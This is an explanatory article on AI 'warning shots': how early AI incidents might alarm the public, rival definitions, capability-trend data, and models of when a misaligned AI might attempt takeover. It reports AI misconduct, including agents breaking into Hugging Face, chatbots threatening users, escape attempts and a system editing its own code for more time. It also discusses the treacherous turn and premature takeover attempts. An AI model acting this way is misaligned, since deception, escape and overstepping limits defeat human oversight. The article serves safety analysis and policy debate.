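# Warning shots in AI safety: how the public and policymakers interpret early harmful incidents, and the comparison with COVID-19

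## Why people expect early AI accidents to matter

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety, a warning shot is an early AI incident, far short of the worst possible, that raises or should raise concern about worse ones. Writers disagree over which incidents qualify, but they share much the same hope that a limited accident might persuade people whom arguments alone have not.

Some people hope that early AI accidents will provide the evidence needed to win support for limits on AI. The gravest harms that some researchers expect from AI, including human extinction, lie in the future, and the harms seen so far are much smaller. Limits on AI cost money and delay useful products, so many people want evidence before they accept them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, took roughly this position before the incidents of 2026. He wrote that he would support much stronger regulation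 given stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger.

Waiting is also risky, as Holden Karnofsky (2025) explained to policymakers in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*. It is hard to regulate a risk that does not exist yet, but a government that waits until it understands the risk well may find that the chance of catastrophe is already too high. Karnofsky was worried because AI no longer had stable limits. Until about a decade earlier, anyone could name simple things that people did easily and AI did badly, such as recognising an object in a photograph or transcribing speech. By 2025, AI systems matched people on the long-standing tests of both, and researchers were struggling to build a test that would stay difficult. If an AI system may soon do almost anything a person can, the list of possible harms is long. Karnofsky's list includes automated cyberattacks and the spread of expertise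 in chemical and biological weapons, and nobody can yet observe most of the harms on it.

A warning shot seems helpful because it would provide evidence of AI's dangers while doing far less harm than a catastrophe. It would help only if people learned the right lesson from it in time, and the reasons to doubt whether they would depend on a few ideas from AI safety.

### The basic ideas

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Societies have made aircraft and medicines safer largely by learning from failures, but nobody would be in a position to apply the lessons of an existential catastrophe. Any practical evidence about these risks therefore has to come from smaller incidents.

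Many AI safety researchers fear misalignment more than any other cause of AI accidents. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers train modern systems partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, rather than writing out each system's aims, and a system may pick up a different aim that happened to earn the same reward. The consequences depend on what the system can reach. A chatbot with an unintended aim can give bad answers, while an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line, can act on that aim on other people's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

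People who accept all of this still disagree about how fast AI will advance. In a slow takeoff, AI grows gradually from modest to transformative capability, and companies and governments gain experience with each generation before the next arrives. In a fast takeoff, the growth is sudden, and a system that improves its own design might go from unremarkable to uncontrollable before anyone outside the laboratory noticed. Either path may have a point of no return, after which no human response could prevent the catastrophe. A warning shot has to come early enough before that point for people to act.

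### The fire alarm argument and the reply to it

The best-known case against waiting for a sign is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essay responds to people who wanted to delay safety research until artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all intellectual work, looked closer.

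Yudkowsky started from a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked groups of three students to fill out a questionnaire in a room as it filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups did nothing about it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky gives the usual explanation that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person stays calm while checking the others, and sees only calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. A fire alarm in this sense is an event that makes it common knowledge that people should act and that acting is socially acceptable.

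Yudkowsky argued that there would be signs of AGI's approach but that none would serve as an alarm, because each would be open to dispute until AGI existed. Part of his case was historical. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Both men were leaders in their fields. Progress depends on what the best-informed people know, and everyone else has less information to judge by.

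Another part of the argument was that AI achievements are ambiguous. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers mostly learned that chess needs less general intelligence than they had supposed. Sceptics can say the same about the next success, and they have often been right about earlier ones. Yudkowsky also recalled asking a conference panel, whose members agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat that they were confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

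Some of his evidence is weaker than the rest. He cited a survey in which AI researchers predicted that all occupations would be automated in 121 years, while others, asked a similar question about all tasks, said 44 years. He took the gap as a sign that the respondents were not really estimating anything. Readers pointed out in comments on the essay that the first group had already estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, which may have pushed their final answer later. His main argument still holds, because it depends only on experts continuing to disagree about what each sign means.

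It is less clear how far Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument applies to accidents, because he was writing about when AGI would arrive and his examples are mostly achievements. Accidents have victims, and they reach people who don't follow AI milestones such as chess matches against machines. Yudkowsky doubted that a shock would make institutions competent, a view he called the law of continued failure. He argued that a country careless enough to protect all its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords will not become competent after thieves expose a hundred million of them, because a country able to learn that lesson would not have made the mistake. This is an intuition illustrated with an invented example, but it can be tested against the record of real disasters. One reader of his essay interpreted the analogy more hopefully, suggesting that people obey fire alarms because schools have drilled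 them since childhood, and that a society might also rehearse its response to an ambiguous sign.

The main reply came from writers who expected a slow takeoff. They argued that if AI becomes part of ordinary life long before it can overpower anyone, its failures will appear there too, at a scale people survive. Engineers can then study the weaker systems before building stronger ones, and governments can see which projects are becoming dangerous and step in. A large but bounded disaster might also lead people to take for granted that AI needs elaborate precautions, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power.

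Some of the same writers saw how this could fail. Each year that AI grows more capable without a catastrophe, the people who warn of one look more like alarmists. Uneventful years are some evidence of safety, but inferring safety from them leads people to worry less as the systems become more powerful.

The expectation that early accidents will matter is also weak because it depends on ample time remaining between those accidents and the arrival of AGI. The same condition was raised about a proposal by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni to watch for "canaries", AI milestones that would show human-level AI was getting near. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the proposal works only if ample time remains between reaching those milestones and the arrival of AGI.

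### How quickly an incident goes out of date

An accident shows what one system could do on the day it happened. How long this stays informative depends on how fast later systems improve, and the best-known measure of that comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean) as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

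P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the length of the task in human time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining term, h, is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. When t equals h the exponent is zero and the formula gives one half. The horizon is a measure of difficulty and does not tell anyone how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

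Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives early time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

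The highest of these estimates are uncertain. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the limit of its ability, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Its estimated time horizon is 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Analysis choices also matter more for the highest estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

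The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (William Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The growth since o1 has been above 30 minutes, so this finding is no reason to discount it.

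Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time of AI time horizons at four months. At that rate, a legislature that takes a year to respond to an accident is writing rules for systems with eight times the horizon of the one that caused it. Those systems need not be eight times as dangerous, and nobody has a good way to convert horizon into danger. Expert bodies also struggle to keep up. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to update the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, within its first year.

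METR published two further assessments in November 2026. The first followed 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI's own help with the research. The scores included those of three internal models, which Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says are better than any the public has seen. When a released model causes an accident, people inside the company may therefore already have better models, which is close to Yudkowsky's point about who knows what. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

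For the second assessment, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially while judgment lagged. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

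The strongest objection to the charts rests on this gap between tidy tasks and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used data from inside AI companies to estimate the length of real research task that AI completes 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, where extrapolations from the benchmarks imply a figure more than thirty times as high. Naam is probably right about the level, but AI is improving at real work too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. And a break-in resembles METR's tasks more than it resembles choosing a research direction, since an agent can check whether it got in, so the faster trend may be the relevant one for that kind of incident.

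People disagree about how much time remains. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will be overthrown. The magazine calls this timeline an outlier, says the consensus even among people who fear such risks is a few years, and adds that many of the premises remain hotly contested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks humanity could realistically pass the point of no return during 2027, though he considers it unlikely.

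On any of these timetables, the value of an early accident depends partly on what people infer from it. They may conclude that later systems could do far worse, or that this was the worst AI can do and the damage was bearable. The accident's value also depends on what governments do about it while that conclusion still applies to the systems in use.

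## What counts as a warning shot

When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, experts disagreed about what to call it. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, said people should take the break-in "as a warning shot to not make them smarter", according to WTOP News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the same outlet that the capabilities behind such attacks also help defenders, and that a story about dangerous models suits a company trying to raise money. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *'Warning shots' for AI*, calls the break-in a warning shot that still has not had the attention it deserves. This assumes that an event can be a warning shot without causing much reaction.

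This disagreement is partly about AI and partly about what "warning shot" means. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term's use in AI safety to Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Writers have since defined it in several incompatible ways, disagreeing over whether a warning shot must do harm and whether it must change anyone's mind.

### The rival definitions

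The strictest definition comes from the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Warning shot*, which defines the term as a "global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk" by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) repeats this wording and points out that large-scale harm has to occur. The definition also requires that existential risk fall because people are more concerned. A war that destroyed the world's chip factories might reduce the risk from AI, but it would not count because it would do so directly. An earlier version of the EA Forum entry required concern about *similar* catastrophes. The editors later removed "similar", so a pandemic that made governments more careful about AI would now qualify.

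The EA Forum's definition is hard to apply, because nobody can observe how high existential risk would have been without the catastrophe. Warning shots also help by definition, so there is no point in asking whether they do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to build AGI, avoids this problem by using the term for a limited disaster, a possible "Chernobyl moment", regardless of how people respond. The paper can therefore argue that a warning shot probably would not change the race much unless it changed what the competitors stand to gain or lose.

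Kokotajlo (2020) asked other AI safety researchers *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* and defined a warning shot by how people react to it. It is an event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risks from AI and more supportive of AI research (presumably safety research). The definition doesn't require any particular amount of harm. His example was an AI system about as clever as a very clever politician that tries to take over the world but takes over only North Korea.

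Kokotajlo later defined "substantial" to mean that the event had to change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who were sceptical or dismissive at the time. One respondent thought this standard was very high. They thought COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about existential risk from pandemics, and that probably no event would ever meet it for any existential risk. Another reader could think of only one event that might, an asteroid that people had to divert from hitting the Earth, and was not sure that even this would persuade half the sceptics.

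The first respondent had more ordinary failures in mind, such as AI systems that embezzle money, threaten their users or desert from an army. Kokotajlo agreed that events that persuade 10% of sceptics were worth considering, and he came to see the choice between 50% and 10% as the main point of disagreement. He thought embezzlement might persuade 10% of sceptics, but that an AI system would almost have to attempt to take over the world to persuade 50%, because sceptics could dismiss an embezzler as an isolated case. He also conceded that it was unfair to count only single events, since a series of minor ones might gradually persuade just as many people.

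Neither percentage is clearly right, and both have the same flaw. They are shares of the people who remain sceptical, who get harder to persuade as earlier incidents convince the easier ones. An incident in 2030 could be just as informative as one in 2026 and not count as a warning shot simply because the remaining sceptics are harder to persuade. It also matters who changes their mind, since a tenth of sceptical ministers could have far more influence than a tenth of sceptical academics. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question which warning shots are likely to be important to which decision makers.

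Other writers use the term for a failure that does no harm but reveals a danger. This is closest to the military meaning, a shot fired wide to make someone stop. AISafety.info gives the example of an AI system that tries to take over a data centre but is stopped before it can do significant harm. The entry adds that some people reserve the term for disasters such as mass death. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines the term as "a non-existential public display of misalignment". This definition allows any amount of harm short of an existential catastrophe, but the public has to see the event and the system has to be misaligned. Read literally, it excludes a terrorist's use of an obedient AI system, although the post later mentions warning shots from misuse.

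### Warning signs, fire alarms, trigger events and near misses

Several related terms overlap with these definitions, and AI Impacts notes that people use them inconsistently. A warning sign is any event that increases concern about a category of extreme risk, whether or not it does harm. The EA Forum entry's examples include the publication of an exceptionally persuasive book on AI safety. A warning shot, as Kokotajlo defines it, is therefore a warning sign that has at least a minimum effect.

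Yudkowsky and Soares define the terms differently in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use "warning signs" for evidence that already exists, including AI systems that tried to escape in laboratory tests, and "warning shots" for major events that might raise more alarm. They complain that people have mostly shrugged at the warning signs. Under the EA Forum's definition, something that people shrug at is not a warning sign.

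A fire alarm, in Yudkowsky's sense, also requires common knowledge. A secret briefing could frighten every minister in a government without being a fire alarm, because none of them would know that the others were frightened too. In the theory of protest, a trigger event is a "highly publicized, shocking incident" that vividly reveals a social problem, even if it provides little information about the future.

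A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. Unlike the other terms, it does not depend on what anyone thinks. A near miss that a company hides is still a near miss, but it cannot be a fire alarm or a trigger event. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies an engineering method for finding hazards, defines the term more broadly, as an unplanned and unacceptable event that causes no loss but could have caused one under different conditions. That would include an escape attempt that a safeguard stopped as designed. An attempt that an engineer stopped only because she happened to be looking at the right screen is much stronger evidence that disaster was close.

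### Gwern's objection

*What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, an essay by Gwern, argues in five steps that people waiting for a warning shot have not said what would count as one.

1. Nothing bad happens in a warning shot. If soldiers at a checkpoint fire on a car and kill the people in it, everyone calls that a shooting.
2. An AI system that attempts something harmful and fails will therefore look incompetent, and perhaps endearing, like a small child who coldly threatens to kill an adult.
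3. People can interpret a harmless failure in opposite ways. Some see the near misses of the Cold War as narrow escapes, while others note that nobody has destroyed a city with a nuclear weapon since 1945 and conclude that the danger was exaggerated.
4. Which interpretation people choose depends on what they already believe. Adults laugh at the child because they know that children almost always grow up to be moral. Nobody has comparable grounds for confidence about AI.
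5. "Warning shot" is therefore the name of a conclusion and not of an observation. Someone who promises to take a risk seriously after a warning shot has promised only to be convinced by "an event which convinces me of that risk".

Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023 and that many people found funny.

The argument works well against sceptics who say they are waiting for a warning shot, but less well against the term itself. "Bestseller" also describes a reaction, and it is useful for describing books that people have already bought, but not as a publisher's rule for choosing what to print. After an incident, Kokotajlo could count the converted sceptics and say whether it was a warning shot on his definition. The sceptics cannot use that definition to decide whether to be converted, because it depends on what they decide.

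The fourth step is also weaker than it looks. Some interpretations of an incident are better than others, even though people interpret incidents in light of what they already believe. Investigators can often find out whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm, and whether the AI system would have succeeded if it had been slightly more capable. People can learn these facts without first agreeing about the future of AI.

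### Whether a disaster would be undeniable

One reader replied to Gwern by rejecting the first step of the argument. The reader defined a warning shot as a disaster on the scale of a successful terrorist attack, with harm so large and undeniable that politicians feel they have to act. Such a disaster would warn of the existential harm that could follow. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* rejects the hope for warning shots, but says that many people who hold it have something like this in mind.

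The reply is partly right, because people can observe a disaster directly, for example by counting the dead. But they can still deny what it means. The same reader conceded that if a hacker group used a rogue AI to do a trillion dollars of damage, people might take it as a warning about terrorism or cybersecurity. *If Anyone Builds It* gives a similar example, in which a terrorist makes a bioweapon with an AI system's help. AI companies might respond that they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the system into helping, the companies might say that a more intelligent system would have noticed the trick.

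People may not even agree that AI was involved. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that researchers have not settled where COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza came from, and that it would be harder still to show that AI had helped someone make a virus. The virus might show no sign of AI's involvement. The company that ran the AI system might have deleted the conversations or might prefer to hide them, and a careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models. *What happened*, a newsletter post on AI policy, uses the term "clean warning shots" for incidents in which AI is unambiguously at the centre.

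According to a comment on *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a study found that sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25% after escalating warning shots that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. People are not very good at predicting their own reactions, so 100,000 deaths might affect sceptics more than they expect. Even so, the study is evidence against the claim that the lesson of such a disaster would be undeniable.

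The reply to Gwern is therefore still circular if it defines a warning shot as a disaster that compels politicians to act, because that definition depends on the reaction. Defining it as an AI disaster that kills 100,000 people avoids the circularity, but then a warning shot is not guaranteed to persuade anyone.

### Harm, evidence and reaction

It would be clearer to describe separately how much harm an incident did, how much evidence it gives about future AI systems, and how people reacted to it. The rival definitions combine these properties differently. The EA Forum's requires great harm and a useful reaction, Kokotajlo's requires only a reaction, and Gwern's requires evidence without harm.

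A discussion among AI safety researchers shows how easily people confuse evidence with the reaction to it. One researcher expected that a warning shot would have to kill someone or cost millions of dollars. Another would count failures that developers caught during training, as long as they could create a consensus among experts. The two disagreed much less than they had supposed, because the first was already confident that there would be plenty of evidence and was thinking about how to get the attention of people who ignore it.

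Bayes' rule makes the difference between evidence and reaction more exact. Let H be the claim that later AI systems will cause a catastrophe unless people act, and let E be an incident. Then

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The odds of H after the incident are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the term in the first square brackets. This ratio is how many times more likely the incident is if H is true than if H is false, and it measures the strength of the evidence. Sceptics whose probability for H rises from 0.10% to 0.25% are using a ratio of about 2.5. Someone who began at 10% and used the same ratio would end at about 22%. They agree on how strong the evidence is, but the sceptics become barely more worried while the other person becomes much more worried. The number of people alarmed by an incident is therefore a poor measure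 of how informative it was.

People will also disagree about the likelihood ratio, so part of Gwern's fourth step still holds. Someone who thinks engineers will fix each flaw as it appears expects a few threatening chatbots whether or not H is true, so their ratio is close to one. But people can state their ratios before an incident happens. A sceptic can avoid the circular reasoning by saying in advance which observations would be surprising, and how surprising.

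Institutions can do something similar by setting criteria in advance. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) shows that other security-critical sectors define an "incident" by clear criteria and include near misses. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, requires reports of some malfunctions that hurt no one.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes criteria for deciding which AI incidents to escalate and applies them to ten incidents. One case that meets the criteria concerns psychological harm. OpenAI disclosed that roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to tell the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting does not meet them, because AI might have helped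 detect the danger but did not cause it. These results do not depend on how alarmed anyone was, though some people will dislike them.

Past events show that the three properties do not always occur together. AI Impacts graded events by their relevance to activists' concerns, the harm they did and the policies that followed. Relevance is a rough but useful substitute for evidence about the future. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was highly relevant to nuclear safety and did too little harm to measure, but no company began building a new nuclear plant in the United States for decades. The cloning of Dolly the sheep harmed nobody and had little relevance to genetically modified food, yet AI Impacts lists it among the events behind Europe's resistance to such food. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but the theory that it came from a laboratory led to no significant change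 in policy.

These grades are rough. AI Impacts is less confident about the examples it did not study in depth, and it notes that American companies had already cancelled many planned reactors before Three Mile Island. It also lists the same result for both mad cow disease and Dolly, so the list doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, the differences are large enough that the amount of harm alone is a poor guide to how people react.

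### The definitions applied to hard cases

The table below applies each definition to five cases. The entries about persuading sceptics are guesses, because nobody has counted how many people such events persuade.

| Case | Global catastrophe that lowers existential risk | Persuades more than 50% of sceptics | Persuades 10% of sceptics | Harmless but revealing failure | Undeniable AI disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
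| A chatbot threatens its users | No | No | Unlikely | Yes | No |
| An AI system tries to escape and its developers catch it in time | No | Unlikely | Possibly | Yes | No |
| An author publishes a persuasive book on AI risk | No | Very unlikely | Possibly | No | No |
| A pandemic breaks out and experts dispute whether AI helped cause it | Yes, if the resulting concern lowers existential risk | Unlikely | Possibly | No | No, because people can deny AI's role |
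| A chatbot error nearly causes a military clash | No | Unlikely | Possibly | Yes | No |

No case counts as a warning shot under every definition. The threatening chatbot does no harm and gives some evidence that its developers cannot fully control it, but people who know that it cannot carry out its threats have little reason to be frightened.

The escape attempt could give much stronger evidence, depending on the details. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* argues that a good warning shot would show both impressive technical ability and clear misalignment. An AI system that discusses escape plans only after enough prompting would probably not convince people, because they could say the user had led it to do so.

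A book does no harm and mostly collects existing evidence, so it matters only through the reaction it causes. Kokotajlo doubted that any book would persuade more than half of the sceptics. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their own book might start a wider reaction, and Kokotajlo's definition doesn't exclude a book that does.

The pandemic is the only case that could meet the EA Forum's definition. It could do so even if AI played no part in it, as long as people became more careful about future catastrophes and existential risk fell. The pandemic would be evidence about AI's dangers only if AI really helped cause it, but people would react to what they believed about AI's role. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* therefore requires only that people perceive AI as the cause. A false belief that AI had caused a pandemic could lead to strong limits on AI without any new evidence that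 AI was dangerous.

Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) summarises an opinion article by Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender that cites a report of a chatbot error involving a Chinese ship. The error it describes is a near miss, though the report has not yet been independently verified. Gebru and Bender argue that policymakers worry too much about hypothetical superintelligence and too little about unreliable AI in high-stakes settings. Such an error is strong evidence that armed forces should not rely on chatbots, but it is little help in judging whether a more capable system would pursue its own aims.

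## Whether a survivable accident would come first

A warning shot can only help if it comes before a catastrophe that nobody survives. Some AI safety researchers doubt that one will come first, while others think it almost has to, because some AI system will make a mistake early on.

### The narrow range

The doubters argue that an AI system too weak to do serious damage would frighten nobody, and that one strong enough to take over would not fail when it tried. Only a system between these two levels could cause an accident that is both frightening and survivable, and the doubters think this range is narrow. A system within it would also have a reason to wait, because an attempt that would probably fail now might succeed later. One proponent could imagine a system gambling on a 1% chance of success because it had little to gain from waiting, but put the chance of something like this happening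 at only about 5%.

The time between AI being able to frighten people and being able to take over depends on how fast it improves. Suppose, for illustration, that taking over requires a time horizon eight times as long as frightening people does. If the horizon doubles every four months, the best systems would get from one to the other in a year. If the ratio were 64, they would take two years. Nobody knows the real ratio, but AI may pass through even a wide range of capability quickly.

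The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the idea that a system would wait the treacherous turn. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, uses another threshold, the point at which a system can stop its operators from shutting it down or changing its goals. A system with bad goals gains by seeming friendly until then, and no longer needs to pretend afterwards. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find good values easier to acquire than to fake, since lies are hard to keep consistent. If he is right, a system with bad goals should reveal them before it becomes good at deception.

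AI systems may not go through a clumsy phase of obvious deception, though. Suppose a company trains a news feed to pick stories that readers label unbiased. Because the system is rewarded for the label, it learns from the start to make stories *seem* unbiased, and it can become very good at manipulating readers without ever telling an obvious lie. Engineers might still catch the manipulation by testing the system on simulated readers whose beliefs they can track.

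The narrow-range argument can hold even if AI capabilities improve gradually. *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a discussion of a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, distinguishes skill at taking over the world from skill at deception and skill at judging whether a takeover would work. All three could improve slowly, but if the last two mature first, the first takeover attempt will succeed. One participant compared this to a mutiny in which discontent grows slowly but the sailors keep quiet until enough of them have joined, so the captain never sees a failed attempt. Real captains sometimes find out in time because a sailor talks or loses his temper, and the other side of the debate is relying on AI systems to be similarly unreliable.

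### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a major accident may happen. They doubt that it would involve the kind of AI they fear most, superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people at almost everything. *If Anyone Builds It* says "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", because humanity has essentially lost once a hostile one exists. Any disaster that people survive will therefore come from a much weaker system, and the response may well be aimed at weaker systems too.

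They also doubt that danger grows in proportion to capability. An AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human did not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the same online supplement, points out that AI systems have already deceived people and tried to remove their own limits, in small and unimpressive ways. For example, a research system made by Sakana AI tried to change its own code to give itself more time for a task. If later cases are each only slightly worse, there may be no event that stands out.

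Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that engineers would learn little from an accident. When fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant line. The cabin's pure oxygen had made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers cannot trace bad behaviour to a part, so they retrain the model until the behaviour is rare. This is a good reason to expect slow engineering progress, but it matters less for governments, which can restrict a technology without knowing which part failed.

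### Harm without the power to take over

The narrow-range argument looks much weaker when applied to people. People and institutions often commit fraud or do great harm with no prospect of seizing power, whereas the argument implies that they would wait until they could conquer the world. Many would-be conquerors have also killed large numbers of people and then lost.

titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, argues that much smaller harms can alarm people. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, and two decades later airline passengers were still taking off their shoes. Seizing a company or robbing Fort Knox is also much easier than conquering the world, and more people want to do it, so AI should make such crimes possible earlier. Some accidents need no bad intentions at all. A military drone built to kill only enemy fighters might mistake a paintball club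 for soldiers.

*Preparing for a warning shot* adds reasons why one might happen, based on how companies now build AI. They retrain and replace their models often, so a misaligned system that expects to lose its aims before it is strong enough to take over might make a clumsy attempt now. It might still wait if it were confident that its successors would share its aims. Capabilities are also uneven, and a system that is excellent at programming could badly misjudge what else a takeover requires. The post claims only that the chance of a warning shot is not trivial. A later comment on it cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example, and the incidents of 2026 show at least that visible failures occur.

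The two sides are partly talking about different accidents. In the discussion of Hubinger's post, one participant gave odds for accidents of increasing severity. The participant assumed that capability does not jump suddenly, that AI systems able to do the damage in question are already doing a significant amount of work, and that nobody has solved the underlying problem in practice.

| Severity of the accident | Estimated chance |
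|---|---|
| Some real damage, but mostly to trust and reputation | 95% |
| Comparable to things the law punishes | 90% |
| A lot of damage, and huge news | 60% |
| An AI system tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

These odds are one person's guesses. The participant who raised the mutiny comparison agreed that lesser accidents would probably happen. He expected them to make institutions only moderately more careful, whereas a failed takeover would make institutions much more careful. The person who gave the odds thought lesser accidents could also make people much more careful. The two disagreed mostly about how people would react, so better forecasts of AI would not settle the disagreement.

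### titotal's model of premature attacks

titotal's main argument is that the first attack will come from whichever system is most overconfident. His title refers to a video-game player who charges in before his team is ready and gets everyone killed. A system that plans to take over has to estimate how long it needs to prepare, and this is very hard to estimate. It cannot wait forever either, because people may discover the plan or a rival system may get there first.

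In the simplest version of titotal's model, 1,000 AI systems are secretly plotting at the same time. Each needs 10 years to reach a given chance of victory, say 80%, but can only estimate how long it needs. The estimates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 2 years, and each system attacks when its estimated time is up. titotal then varied the assumptions.

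| Version of the model | Time really needed | Standard deviation of the guesses | First attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 systems at once | 10 years | 2 years | Most often at about 3.8 years |
| 10 systems at once | 10 years | 2 years | Most often at about 7.5 years |
| Releases spread over 5 years | Falls from 10 years to 1 | Falls from 3 years to 1 | Median at 1.7 years, with a median error of 7.6 years |
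| Releases spread over 50 years | Falls from 100 years to 1 | Falls from 10 years to 0.1 | Well prepared, and the AI wins |
| The same, with a shorter time needed at first | Falls from 70 years to 1 | Presumably as above | Premature |

The first two results follow from the statistics of extremes. The lowest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, which here makes the first attack about six and a half years early. With 10 draws, it is about 1.5 standard deviations below, which makes the attack about three years early. No system attacks early only if every system guesses 10 years or more, which has a one in 1,024 chance with 10 systems and a one in eight chance with three. titotal also found that with only three systems, the first attack has a decent chance of being on time.

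The 50-year version shows how the AI could win. An early system that needs 100 years and guesses three standard deviations too low plans to attack in year 70, but the accurate systems released around year 50 have already attacked by then. If the early system needs only 70 years, the same error leads it to attack in year 40, before the accurate systems exist. So the AI wins when capabilities improve quickly and the early systems' errors are small compared with the time they think they need. titotal considers this unlikely.

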